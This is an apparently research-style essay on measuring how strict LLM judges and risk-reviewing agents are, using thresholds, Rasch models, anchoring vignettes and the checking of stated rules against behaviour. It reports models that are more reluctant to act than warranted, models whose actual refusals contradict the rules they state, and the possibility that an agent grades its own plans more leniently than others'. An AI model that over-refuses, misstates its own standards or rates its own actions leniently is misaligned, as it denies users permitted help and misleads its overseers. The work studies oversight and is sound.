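ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The correct answer is "Yes" if ΔU is above zero. A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it to 0, so ΔU is +2 and the answer is "Yes". An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps takes it to −5, so ΔU is −3 and the answer is "No". In a dangerously wet room (v = +3), ΔU is −2 for the humidifier and +3 for the dehumidifier. Both rooms require the same knowledge of what the tools do, and only the room's state changes the answer for each tool. A tool can also overshoot. An ice bath for a slightly hot person leaves them slightly cold, so ΔU is 0 and the answer is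 "No".

Two language models annotated the tools' properties. Applying the rule to these annotations produced a main set of 1,880 questions, split equally between "Yes" and "No" answers. A model from another family later re-annotated 150 of the records. It matched 92 per cent of the judgements about which physical quantity a tool affects but only 67 per cent of those about strength. Dong and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors at the rate of these disagreements, and the ranking of the tested models barely changed.

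For each model they fitted a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each score:

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope a measures discrimination, and the threshold τ is the score at which the model is equally likely to say "Yes" and "No". With a = 0.5 and τ = +2, for instance, a model would approve 12 per cent of actions scored −2, 38 per cent of those scored +1 and 62 per cent of those scored +3. A positive τ means the model is more reluctant to act than the rule. Dong and colleagues call such a model conservative, and it is strict if "No, that isn't wise" counts as a flag.

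They fitted 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, 39 of them with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The threshold was well determined for 21 of those 39: the slope was steep enough, the error was small enough and τ fell within the range of the scores. Eighteen of the 21 were reluctant to act. The rest of the 39 either separated good actions from bad ones too poorly for a threshold to mean much, or had a threshold beyond the end of the scale.

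Model size doesn't explain the differences in threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. The earlier release approved about 44 per cent of the helpful actions and 22 per cent of the others, while the later one approved 76 and 48 per cent. Accuracy rose from 61 to 64 per cent, so a company that tracked only accuracy when switching releases would miss most of the change. Changing a setting can also move the threshold. With reasoning switched on, the threshold of Qwen3.5-27B fell from +2.67 to +1.57, while its slope hardly changed.

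### Separating the threshold from a liking for "No"

The reversed wordings mentioned earlier show how much of a model's reluctance is a tendency to answer "No". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with three such wordings, including "Is using the tool a mistake?", and averaged the results as in the calculation of c₀ and b above.

| Model | Threshold, usual wording | Threshold without word preference | Preference for "No" |
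|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

With the usual wording, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-2-27b look about equally reluctant. But GLM answers "No" to most questions, whether they ask if a choice is wise or if it is a mistake. After correcting for this, it favors acting slightly more than the rule does. Gemma's reluctance is real in the sense that it mostly answers "No" to "Is this wise?" and "Yes" to "Is this a mistake?" Rewording the question without reversing it mattered less. Under each of five alternatives to "wise choice", such as "appropriate" or "the right tool", at least 15 of the 16 models stayed reluctant, although "makes sense" lowered the typical threshold by almost a full step.

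"Reluctant" here means more reluctant than the rule, which approves any improvement, however slight, and ignores side effects. No people took the test, so we don't know whether a sensible person would also set the threshold at zero.

A bigger problem with reading τ as a position on the scale is that the fitted curve assumes models say "Yes" more often as the evidence gets stronger, and they mostly don't. For the median of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers was between 13 and 17 per cent at all three negative scores, jumped to 40 per cent at zero, and stayed between 43 and 52 per cent at the positive scores. In nine of the models the share never reached half, so their τ is a point where the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent even though the observed share never does. Dong and colleagues therefore trust only the sign of τ and its rank among models.

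They also show that τ is almost exactly a linear function of c/d′ (τ ≈ −0.09 + 3.22 c/d′). If two models both have a c of 0.5, the one with a d′ of 1 gets a τ of 1.52 and the one with a d′ of 2 gets 0.72, so a model that discriminates better can look less reluctant even though c is the same. FLIPACT gives every model the same zero, but it is less clear that the distances from zero mean much.

### Moving the threshold and nothing else

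If the threshold is a separate quantity, researchers should be able to move it without changing how well a model tells cases apart. Dong and colleagues tried this with steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. The vector came from a simple classifier trained to predict the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers from its activations, without using the correct answers. On When2Call, steering raised the share of examples on which Mistral-Small called a tool from 37 to 55 per cent, and c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by 3 points. But only 11 of the 16 models moved significantly towards acting, and only four of those passed every check, including a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

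They then made the change permanent by distillation, training each of four models to imitate a steered copy of itself. The results below are for questions the models hadn't seen in training.

| Model | Slope a, before and after | Threshold τ, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
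| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

The thresholds moved a lot, but the slopes did not change significantly. A modest change in slope is still possible for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. However, on five outside benchmarks, a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the threshold stayed within 0.02 of its original value for all four models. The same training with a random vector had very little effect.

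Distillation largely transferred a preference for the word "Yes". For Qwen3-8B, the share of actions approved rose by 30 points under the usual wording and fell by 11 under the reversed wordings, and the other three models' answers also mostly followed the word. Dong and colleagues tested two of the models on two benchmarks with no "Yes" option, and distillation made both models readier to act there too, so something more than the word also transferred. However, simply training Qwen3-8B to say "Yes" more often produced half to three quarters of that effect.

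A developer can therefore change how readily a model raises flags, perhaps unintentionally, without improving the information behind them. Accuracy may rise or fall. After distillation, balanced accuracy on outside benchmarks rose by up to 6 points where a model was initially reluctant to act. Where it was initially too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell by a few points or stayed about the same, though Mistral lost almost 10 points on one benchmark.

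### Why the value has to come from your own cases

A model's threshold (c) on FLIPACT is a poor predictor of its threshold on other benchmarks. Across 18 models, the correlation was −0.01 on When2Call, −0.02 on QuestBench (which tests whether a model notices missing information) and +0.19 on When2Tool. It was +0.51 on BFCL, another tool-calling benchmark, but drops to +0.21 without the three models with the lowest thresholds. Discrimination on FLIPACT was a much better predictor of discrimination on the other benchmarks, with correlations of about 0.7 on three of the four.

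Part of the reason may be that c on each benchmark depends on its cases and on the answers it allows, as described earlier. The 18 models also have rather similar thresholds, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Or a model may have no single readiness to act that applies to both humidifiers and software tools. Dong and colleagues leave this open.

Yet when they lowered models' thresholds by distillation, c fell in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that they could score. So a shift measured on one test seems to predict the direction of the shift on another, even though the level doesn't carry over.

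The threshold has to come from the application itself, and a rough estimate doesn't take many cases. Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting, whether or not the models needed it, and accuracy fell in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to decide which way to steer and how hard, accuracy fell in only one combination.

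### Temperature changes both quantities

In his experiment on factual questions, Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, changes the model's threshold. In studies of human perception, changing the rewards for right and wrong answers moves people's thresholds without changing their discrimination. Cacioli predicted that temperature would have the same effect, and ran his three models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0.

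The threshold moved, but discrimination changed too. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, c rose from −2.51 to −1.43 between the lowest and highest temperatures, while discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Accuracy fell from 59 to 34 per cent, so the model hadn't become more knowledgeable. In a perception experiment, the stimuli stay the same when the rewards change, but a model writes different answers at a higher temperature, so its confidence applies to different answers.

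Temperature may have a simpler effect on one-word verdicts about a fixed text. If a judge can only output "unsafe" or "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is σ(m/T), where m is the model's internal score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and T is the temperature. This probability is 50 per cent at m = 0 for every T, so changing the temperature doesn't move the cut-off. But a higher temperature makes the verdicts around the cut-off more random, which lowers d′ and pulls c towards zero. A judge that reasons in writing before its verdict is closer to Cacioli's case, because its reasoning will vary as well. Either way, the reference set needs to be run at the temperature the system uses in practice.

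### A ladder of actions

When a harm can be given a probability, an overseer can build a graded scale directly. In an invented example, an agent reviews 120 actions, 20 at each of six levels of risk, and the overseer counts how many the agent calls "risky".

| Chance of data loss | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 0% | 5% | 20% | 55% | 85% | 100% |

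The threshold is the chance of loss at which the agent flags half of the actions. The agent flags 20 per cent of actions when the chance is 5 per cent and 55 per cent when it is 10 per cent, so linear interpolation puts the threshold at about 9 per cent. With 20 actions per level, one standard error either way covers roughly 7.5 to 11 per cent. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which actions are truly unsafe, including the borderline ones. A reader can take "risky" from this agent to mean a chance of loss of about 9 per cent or more.

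If each case states the chances ("this migration fails one time in ten"), the ladder measures the cut-off alone. If the agent has to infer them from the command and the environment, the result also reflects its estimation errors, so an agent that mistakes a 5 per cent chance for 10 per cent will look stricter than it is. Running both versions shows how much of the agent's apparent strictness comes from its cut-off and how much from poor estimates.

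The overseer can then vary the size of the loss. Suppose the first ladder put one day's work at stake, and a second puts ten days' work at stake and adds levels at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per cent.

| Threshold when ten days' work is at stake | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| About 9% | The agent looks only at the chance of loss |
| About 3% | It takes size into account, but less than proportionally |
| About 0.9% | It weighs chance times size |
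| Well below 0.9% | It treats large losses as disproportionately bad |

An agent may not take size into account. In FLIPACT, no model said "Yes" reliably more often to an action that brought three steps of improvement than to one that brought a single step. The models gave one-word answers about household tools, mostly without reasoning, so a current agent may do better, but checking with the second ladder takes little effort.

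An agent that grades risk from low to critical has a separate threshold between each pair of adjacent grades, and rater models from psychology can estimate them all together.

### When the flag rate rises

If a reviewing agent flags 11 per cent of commands in March and 18 per cent in April, either its threshold has fallen or the commands have changed, and a reader can't tell which from the log alone. Suppose an agent behaves like System B, with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, and the reference set contains 100 unsafe and 100 safe commands.

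| | Unsafe share of commands | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate in use | Flags on the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10% | 50% | 7% | 11% | 57 |
| April, if more commands are unsafe | 26% | 50% | 7% | 18% | 57 |
| April, if the threshold has fallen | 10% | 64% | 13% | 18% | 77 |

Rerunning the reference set separates the two explanations, because its cases stay the same. If it still produces about 57 flags, the agent's threshold hasn't moved and the commands must have changed. If it produces 77, c has fallen from +0.74 to +0.38 with no change in d′. (If hits had risen while false alarms fell, the agent would have become better at telling the cases apart, which is a different kind of change.)

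The two runs should be compared case by case. Treated as separate estimates, their values of c differ by little more than two standard errors. But suppose 23 commands gained a flag between the runs and three lost one. Random variation should produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, and it would produce a split that uneven less than one time in 10,000. This is McNemar's test, which Dong and colleagues used to check the effects of steering.

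If the reference set shows no change, more of the commands may now be unsafe, or the safe ones may look more dangerous, for instance because a team has started cleaning up old databases. Checking a random sample of flagged commands by hand will usually show which. In March, 44 per cent of this agent's flags were right. That share would rise to about 71 per cent if more commands were unsafe, and fall to about 28 per cent if the extra flags were all false alarms.

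The reference set should be rerun after every change to the model, the prompt or the policy, and on a regular schedule, since a provider may update a hosted model without announcing it. The set also has to stay out of the training data. When Dong and colleagues trained their four models on FLIPACT's correct answers, accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, but the models' discrimination on outside benchmarks didn't consistently improve. A system trained on the reference set, or on cases very like it, could therefore do well on the set while still flagging real commands as it did before.

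## Comparing strictness across systems, people and rating scales

Two reviewers that grade risk from low to critical can agree on where "medium" starts but disagree on where "critical" does. They may also review different cases, so the one that gives more "high" grades could be stricter or could just have riskier cases. Examiners have the same problem with human markers, and one of their most widely used tools for it is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989.

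### The model term by term

The model describes how likely a rater is to give a case one grade rather than the grade just below it:

log[ P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1) ] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. At 0 the two grades are equally likely, at +1 the higher grade is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one, and at −1 it is the other way round. The unit is the logit. Four terms produce this number:

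- θ, the case: how risky the action is.
- δ, the item: how hard it is for any action to get a high grade on the question asked. "Could this destroy the company?" has a higher δ than "Could this delete a file?"
- α, the rater: how reluctant this rater is to give high grades.
- τₖ, the step: how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k.

In an invented example, an action has θ = 1, a question has δ = 0, and the steps up to "medium", "high" and "critical" are −1, 0.5 and 2. For a rater with α = 0, the three log odds are 2, 0.5 and −1. "Low" has a weight of 1, and each later weight is the previous one multiplied by e² for "medium", e^0.5 for "high" and e^−1 for "critical". The probability of each rating is its weight divided by the total.

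| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with α = 0 | 4% | 29% | 49% | 18% |
| Rater with α = 1 | 18% | 49% | 29% | 4% |

One logit between the raters is enough to change the most likely grade from "high" to "medium".

If reviewers A and B grade different commands, the model can't separate a strict reviewer from risky commands, because adding 1 to a reviewer's α and to the θ of every command it grades leaves every probability the same. Having both reviewers grade the same commands solves this. Suppose A answers "high" and B "medium" on 54 of them, and the reverse happens on 20. The case, the question and the step are the same for both reviewers, so their effects cancel, and the ratio 54/20 estimates e^(α_B − α_A). Its logarithm is about 1, so B's estimated α is about one logit higher than A's, with a standard error of about 0.26.

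That difference also lets us compare the commands they didn't share. If we set A's term at −0.5 and B's at +0.5 (only the gap matters), and the item and step terms at zero, a command's risk is its log odds plus the reviewer's term.

| Command | Graded by | "High" | "Medium" | Log odds | Reviewer's α | Risk θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A only | 73 runs | 27 runs | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | B only | 62 runs | 38 runs | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |

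Command Y is the riskier one, although it got "high" less often.

A limitation of this simple approach is that it describes each rater with a single number. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), models in this family typically treat a rater's severity as constant across everything the rater grades, which may be unrealistic, and many also assume that all raters are equally consistent.

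The graded response model drops the second assumption. It describes the probability of a given grade or any higher one:

P(grade ≥ k) = σ(a(θ − βₖ))

This is the curve that Dong and colleagues fitted to yes-or-no answers, except that each grade has its own threshold βₖ. As before, *a* stands for discrimination. The β for "high" is the point where "high" begins. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model to seven judges, each with four versions of a prompt that differed only in typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. No judge met both of their reliability standards on every criterion. They also warn against comparing *a* and β between judges that use different parts of the scale. A judge that gives all the scores from 1 to 5 has four thresholds, while one that gives only 3, 4 or 5 has two, and the two sets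 don't correspond.

The model also requires the thresholds βₖ to rise from grade to grade. The Rasch steps τₖ can come out in the wrong order, which is useful.

### Nine models on a human scale

The most direct comparison of language models with people on a graded scale concerns hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a corpus of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled. Its ten questions range from mild ones, such as whether a comment is negative, disrespectful or insulting, to grave ones, such as whether it dehumanises a group, calls for violence against it or calls for mass killing. There is also an overall question about hate speech. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, answered all ten questions about 5,990 of the comments.

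The reader has to check what the top grade on a scale stands for before interpreting any severity figure. Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", and the higher grades on their scale mean more hateful, so a rater with high "severity" flags less and is lenient. They describe a model that starts flagging less as a "stricter rater". *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, but its top grade means a good summary, so a severe rater there is strict in the ordinary sense.

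Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale using only the nine models' answers. The models ordered the comments much as people had, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.916. But the rank correlation doesn't capture how far apart the questions lay on the scale. Those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further above the milder ones than on the human scale. So, relative to what they labelled disrespectful, the models required a more extreme comment than people did before labelling it a call for violence.

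The models also used some of the grades oddly. Each question except the overall one has five answers, and on a working scale the step up to "strongly agree" should be higher than the step up to "agree". For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps were in no consistent order. If the step up to "agree" is at 2 and the step up to "strongly agree" is at 0.5, "agree" is more likely than the answer below it only when θ − δ − α is above 2, and more likely than "strongly agree" only when θ − δ − α is below 0.5. Both can't be true at once, so "agree" is never the most likely answer and doesn't work as a separate grade.

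The usual statistic for agreement between raters doesn't reveal this. On the violence question the models' Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.758, against 0.697 for the human annotators. The agreement figures come from 70 comments, a smaller set than the 5,990 used for the steps. Raters can agree well because they all use the ends of the scale and skip the middle. Perhaps the middle grades have little to describe, because a comment either calls for violence or doesn't. Humans had trouble here too: the genocide question had already been reduced to two answers when the corpus was built. If a risk reviewer's "high" behaved this way, merging it with a neighbouring grade would lose little information.

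Sachdeva and Boudol then compared the models with people by fixing the comments and questions at their human values and estimating only the models' α and the steps. They used the 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. All nine models flagged more readily than the median human. GPT-5.4 was closest, with an α of −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, with −1.27. Compared with a human at zero, GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent grades were about 1.2 times as high, and Llama's were about 3.6 times as high.

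Across a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (r = 0.52 between α and an index of general capability). This correlation leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and models from one company differed widely. Sachdeva and Boudol acknowledge that more capable models are also mostly newer, so the cause might be a change in training rather than better judgement.

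A single α for each model doesn't show how its strictness varies between questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave each combination of model and question its own correction, 30 of the 90 corrections were statistically significant. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their α would predict, and they generally affirmed dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65 per cent of people called it dehumanising, compared with 22 per cent of the models. Another comment was about violence against disabled people. Around 88 per cent of both people and models called it violent, but 75 per cent of people and 11 per cent of the models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think that the models read the more serious questions more literally and use "hate speech" for almost any hostile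 language near the name of a group, possibly because of safety training. So the same model can be stricter than people about a broad label and more lenient about a specific accusation. An overseer would do well to test "unsafe" and "would leak personal data" separately.

The questionnaire's format also affects how readily models flag. Most of the models flagged less readily when the genocide question came first and the mildest one last. The change was significant for the four least capable of the nine, whose odds of moving up a grade fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. MiniMax M2.5 flagged more readily when it answered one question at a time. Its α fell from −0.40 to −1.03, which nearly doubles its odds of moving up a grade.

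Strictness also varied with the target of a comment, which an average over all comments would hide. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from their general α, and most of them flagged comments about gay people less readily.

### Essay graders and new model versions

The largest study of how much judges differ in strictness, and how their strictness changes when a provider updates a model, is about school essays, not safety. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 Portuguese essays written for Brazil's national school exam, using a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each of its essays three times, which is rarely possible with human markers. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses in advance, though the only evidence for the date is in Sunkavalli's own records.

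The most lenient of the twelve judges, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below them, a spread of 219 points. All twelve had a correlation with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that picked its judge by correlation could end up with one anywhere in that range of strictness without knowing it.

Two trained markers had scored each of the English essays, so the models can be compared with trained people. The two markers' averages differed by about 1 per cent of the scale or less, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent of it. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the range across eleven raters will usually be larger than the gap between two, but the standard deviation among the models was still 8 to 15 times that implied by the gap between the two markers.

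Updates moved the Portuguese marks in both directions:

| Change of model | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli reached every model through one hosting platform, so the software around a model may have contributed to the shifts. Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and the English essays. Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change a judge's strictness and leave agreement the same. Agreement is still less useful than the average mark for detecting a change in strictness, because it doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

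Having the old and new versions mark the same few essays is enough to detect most of these changes. With 20 essays, a paired test detected four of the five shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Shared essays can also be used to partly correct a judge's marks. If the pass mark is 600, Nova Lite failed 56 per cent of all the essays when their human marks were passes. Subtracting its average error, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, cut that to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent now passed when their human marks were fails. The correction moves the threshold but can't make the judge better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones. Averaging repeated marks made them more stable but didn't remove the bias.

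A correction for a judge's strictness also transfers poorly to other conditions. On the same essays, asking for one overall mark instead of five partial ones shifted some judges' strictness by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the ranking of judges by strictness mostly unchanged, but rewording the English ones changed it considerably. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher towards better essays, so a single correction per judge would be wrong for both the weakest and the strongest essays. A safety reviewer might similarly be strict about small risks and lenient about grave ones, which is a reason to include cases from the whole range in the shared set.

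### When the scale changes

The same model may grade the same text differently on a different scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative values, and allowed either whole numbers only or any number. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided it into equal thirds.

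Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20 per cent of texts in a different third. Some of this movement may not come from the scale, because the measure doesn't subtract the changes that identical reruns would produce. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, particularly to negative values on the scale. Survey researchers have found something similar in people, who tend to read 0 as the absence of a quality and −5 as the presence of its opposite. Neither toxicity nor risk has an opposite, so a risk scale should probably start at zero. A detailed scoring guide didn't make the models' scores any steadier.

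One reviewer's "7 out of 10" therefore can't reliably be converted into another's "high" by arithmetic. Both reviewers need to grade the shared cases, each on the scale they normally use.

A scale's grades may measure how far models agree rather than the amount of harm. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the verdicts of three guard models into a five-level safety scale for requests and responses that accompany images. The top and bottom levels mean that all three models agreed, and the three middle levels mean that they didn't. A case in the middle could be moderately harmful, or seriously harmful in a way that one model's policy doesn't cover, much like the cases that Qwen3Guard calls "Controversial".

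Wang and colleagues checked the order of the levels. In two other datasets, the share of cases labelled unsafe rose with each level. Human annotators also compared pairs of cases from adjacent levels. They judged the higher-level case riskier 62 per cent of the time and the lower-level case riskier 16 per cent of the time, and called the rest ties. For pairs at least two levels apart, the figures were 80 and 6 per cent. The levels are in a sensible order, but a difference of one level in a single case is weak evidence of a difference in risk.

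### Anchoring vignettes

Shared cases are harder to arrange when each rater reports on itself. Survey researchers have this problem when they ask people about their own health or political influence. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from Sen. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest levels of literacy and longevity but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor medical facilities and low longevity, has one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala. People in these places seem to have very different thresholds for calling themselves ill.

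King and colleagues ask each person to rate themselves and then to rate the people described in several short passages, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale. In the vignettes about political influence, everyone described lacks clean drinking water. One person is about to vote the government out over it, another is collecting signatures, and the last can't vote and suffers in silence. Every respondent rates the same descriptions, so differences in their ratings show differences in how they use the scale.

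Applied to two agents that grade their own planned actions, the method could look like this invented example:

| Action | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a test server | Low | Low |
| Delete a branch that a colleague has copied | Medium | Low |
| Delete a branch that nobody has copied | High | Medium |
| Delete a production database without a backup | Critical | High |
| The agent's own planned action | Medium | Medium |

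Both agents call their own plan "medium", but A rates its plan as risky as deleting a branch that has a copy, while B rates its plan as risky as deleting the only copy. On A's scale, B's plan would be "high".

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each rater uses the grades in the same way for itself as for the described cases. An agent that has learned to finish tasks might well grade its own plans more gently than someone else's. An overseer can test for this by presenting the agent's own earlier plans to it as another agent's.

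The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that all raters understand each description in the same way. They may grade it differently, but they must be grading the same quality. The hate-speech results give reason to doubt this, because people and models seem to have meant different things by "dehumanises" and by a call for mass killing. Vignettes can correct for different thresholds on a shared scale of risk, but not for one agent grading the danger to data while the other grades the breach of an instruction.

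No published study seems to have tried anchoring vignettes on AI safety ratings. The two studies above come closest. They aligned raters through shared comments and shared essays, but in neither did a system rate its own actions. Whether response consistency holds for AI agents is therefore an open question, though investigating it would take fairly few resources.

### Stricter than whom?

The human labels in all these comparisons also depend on the annotators' thresholds. If annotators are too tolerant, a model that matches them is too tolerant as well, and a model that looks too strict by comparison may be right.

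The objection is correct about the zero point, because human raters differ in where they draw the line. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work showing that annotators label comments differently when the target is a group they identify with. Combining annotators' labels adds another threshold. The toxicity labels that Jo and colleagues used record the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, and a user who counts a comment as toxic above 50 per cent will get a more lenient standard than one who sets the limit at 20 per cent. Close agreement between raters doesn't establish a zero point either. The two trained essay markers differed by less than 1 per cent of the scale on average, but their shared training may have given them the same threshold.

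The differences between systems mostly don't depend on the human marks. When Sunkavalli measured the essay judges against their own average instead, their order and the 219-point spread stayed the same, and only the location of zero changed. A reader can therefore conclude that Sonnet 4.6 marks lower than Llama 3.3 without a human standard, but needs one to conclude that it marks too low. The human standard here comes from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who the markers were.

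"Too strict" always means stricter than some group, and whoever uses the phrase should name that group. For the hate-speech models, the comparison is with the median annotator of one largely English corpus. For a company's command reviewer, it could be with the engineers who would have to repair the damage or the customers whose data is at stake, and these two groups may well disagree. If both labeled the shared cases, the overseer could see how much they disagree and decide whose threshold the reviewer should match.

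## Asking the system to state its own standard

An overseer can also ask a system what it means by "risky". Three questions are useful because the overseer can check the answers against what the system does. The check has to happen in a new conversation that contains neither the question nor the answer. Otherwise the system may follow the rule it stated only because the rule is in the conversation.

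| Question | Example | Test in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word | "What chance of data loss makes an action risky?" | Submit cases on both sides of the stated limit |
| Predict the verdict | "Would you call this command risky?" | Submit the command and compare |
| Name a change that would reverse the verdict | "What would have to be different for you to call it safe?" | Make the change and submit the edited case |

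The agent in the ladder example called actions risky once the chance of data loss reached about 9 per cent. If it defined "risky" as any chance above 1 per cent, it would seem far stricter than it is, and a reader should go by the 9 per cent.

### Stated rules and actual refusals

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the first question on refusals. For each of 45 categories of harm, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini had to state their default response, their conditions for refusing and complying, and whether the phrasing of a request mattered. They then received 450 harmful requests and 9,000 altered versions of those requests in fresh conversations.

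DeepSeek stated an absolute rule of refusal in 34 of the 45 categories and Llama in 36, but they refused only 66 and 56 per cent of the original requests, respectively. DeepSeek, for example, stated an absolute rule against religious proselytising and then fulfilled all ten requests in that category, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. o4-mini wouldn't describe its policy in 13 categories. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five categories.

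Mittal also gives each model a consistency score, from 0.25 for Llama to 0.80 for o4-mini, but the score mostly measures how often a model refuses. Every mismatch arose on the harmful requests, where all the types of rule predict refusal, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly whatever exceptions it had stated. The altered versions also include other languages, and Mittal detected most refusals with a list of phrases such as "I cannot". If the list was only in English, refusals in Chinese counted as compliance.

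In one prompt, Mittal asks the model for a request it would answer, one it would never answer, and the key difference between them. This would be useful to an overseer, who could submit both requests and vary the stated difference, but couldn't test an answer like "it depends on the context".

### Predicting a refusal

The second question is easier for a system because it has a concrete case to consider. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, put it to four models. The study used 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, covering ten topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, and an automated classifier recorded whether it refused, counting partial refusals as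 refusals.

In these results, a predicted refusal counts as a flag, and an actual refusal as a case that deserved one.

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Accuracy at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 76.3% |

Llama has about the same d′ as Sonnet 4.5, but its accuracy is 16 points lower because it predicted far too many refusals. With the same d′ and its threshold at the midpoint, it would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. (Its d′ may be too high, though. Llama wrongly predicted a refusal for 31 per cent of the requests it consistently answered, whereas the reported d′ and c imply about 22 per cent. A d′ of about 2.8 would fit better.)

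Predictions were much less accurate near the boundary, on requests that a model refused in some versions and answered in others. Accuracy on these requests was 56 to 79 per cent, against 94 to 100 per cent on the others for every model except Llama. Gondil reports that d′ fell by 40 to 75 per cent, but the accuracies are better evidence because d′ has no clear meaning for a group of requests that a model always answers. Such a group contains no refusals from which to calculate a hit rate. GPT-5.2's d′ of 1.78 on such requests is close to the 1.80 produced by adding half a flag and one case to an empty count.

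Some of the fall in accuracy was unavoidable. If a model refuses one version of a request out of three, always predicting "I will answer" is right 67 per cent of the time. Near the boundary, the Claude models did somewhat better, at 75 to 79 per cent, while GPT-5.2 and Llama did no better or worse. With one response to each of three versions, a request's refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, yet Gondil presents it as a finding that almost no request had a rate between 40 and 60 per cent.

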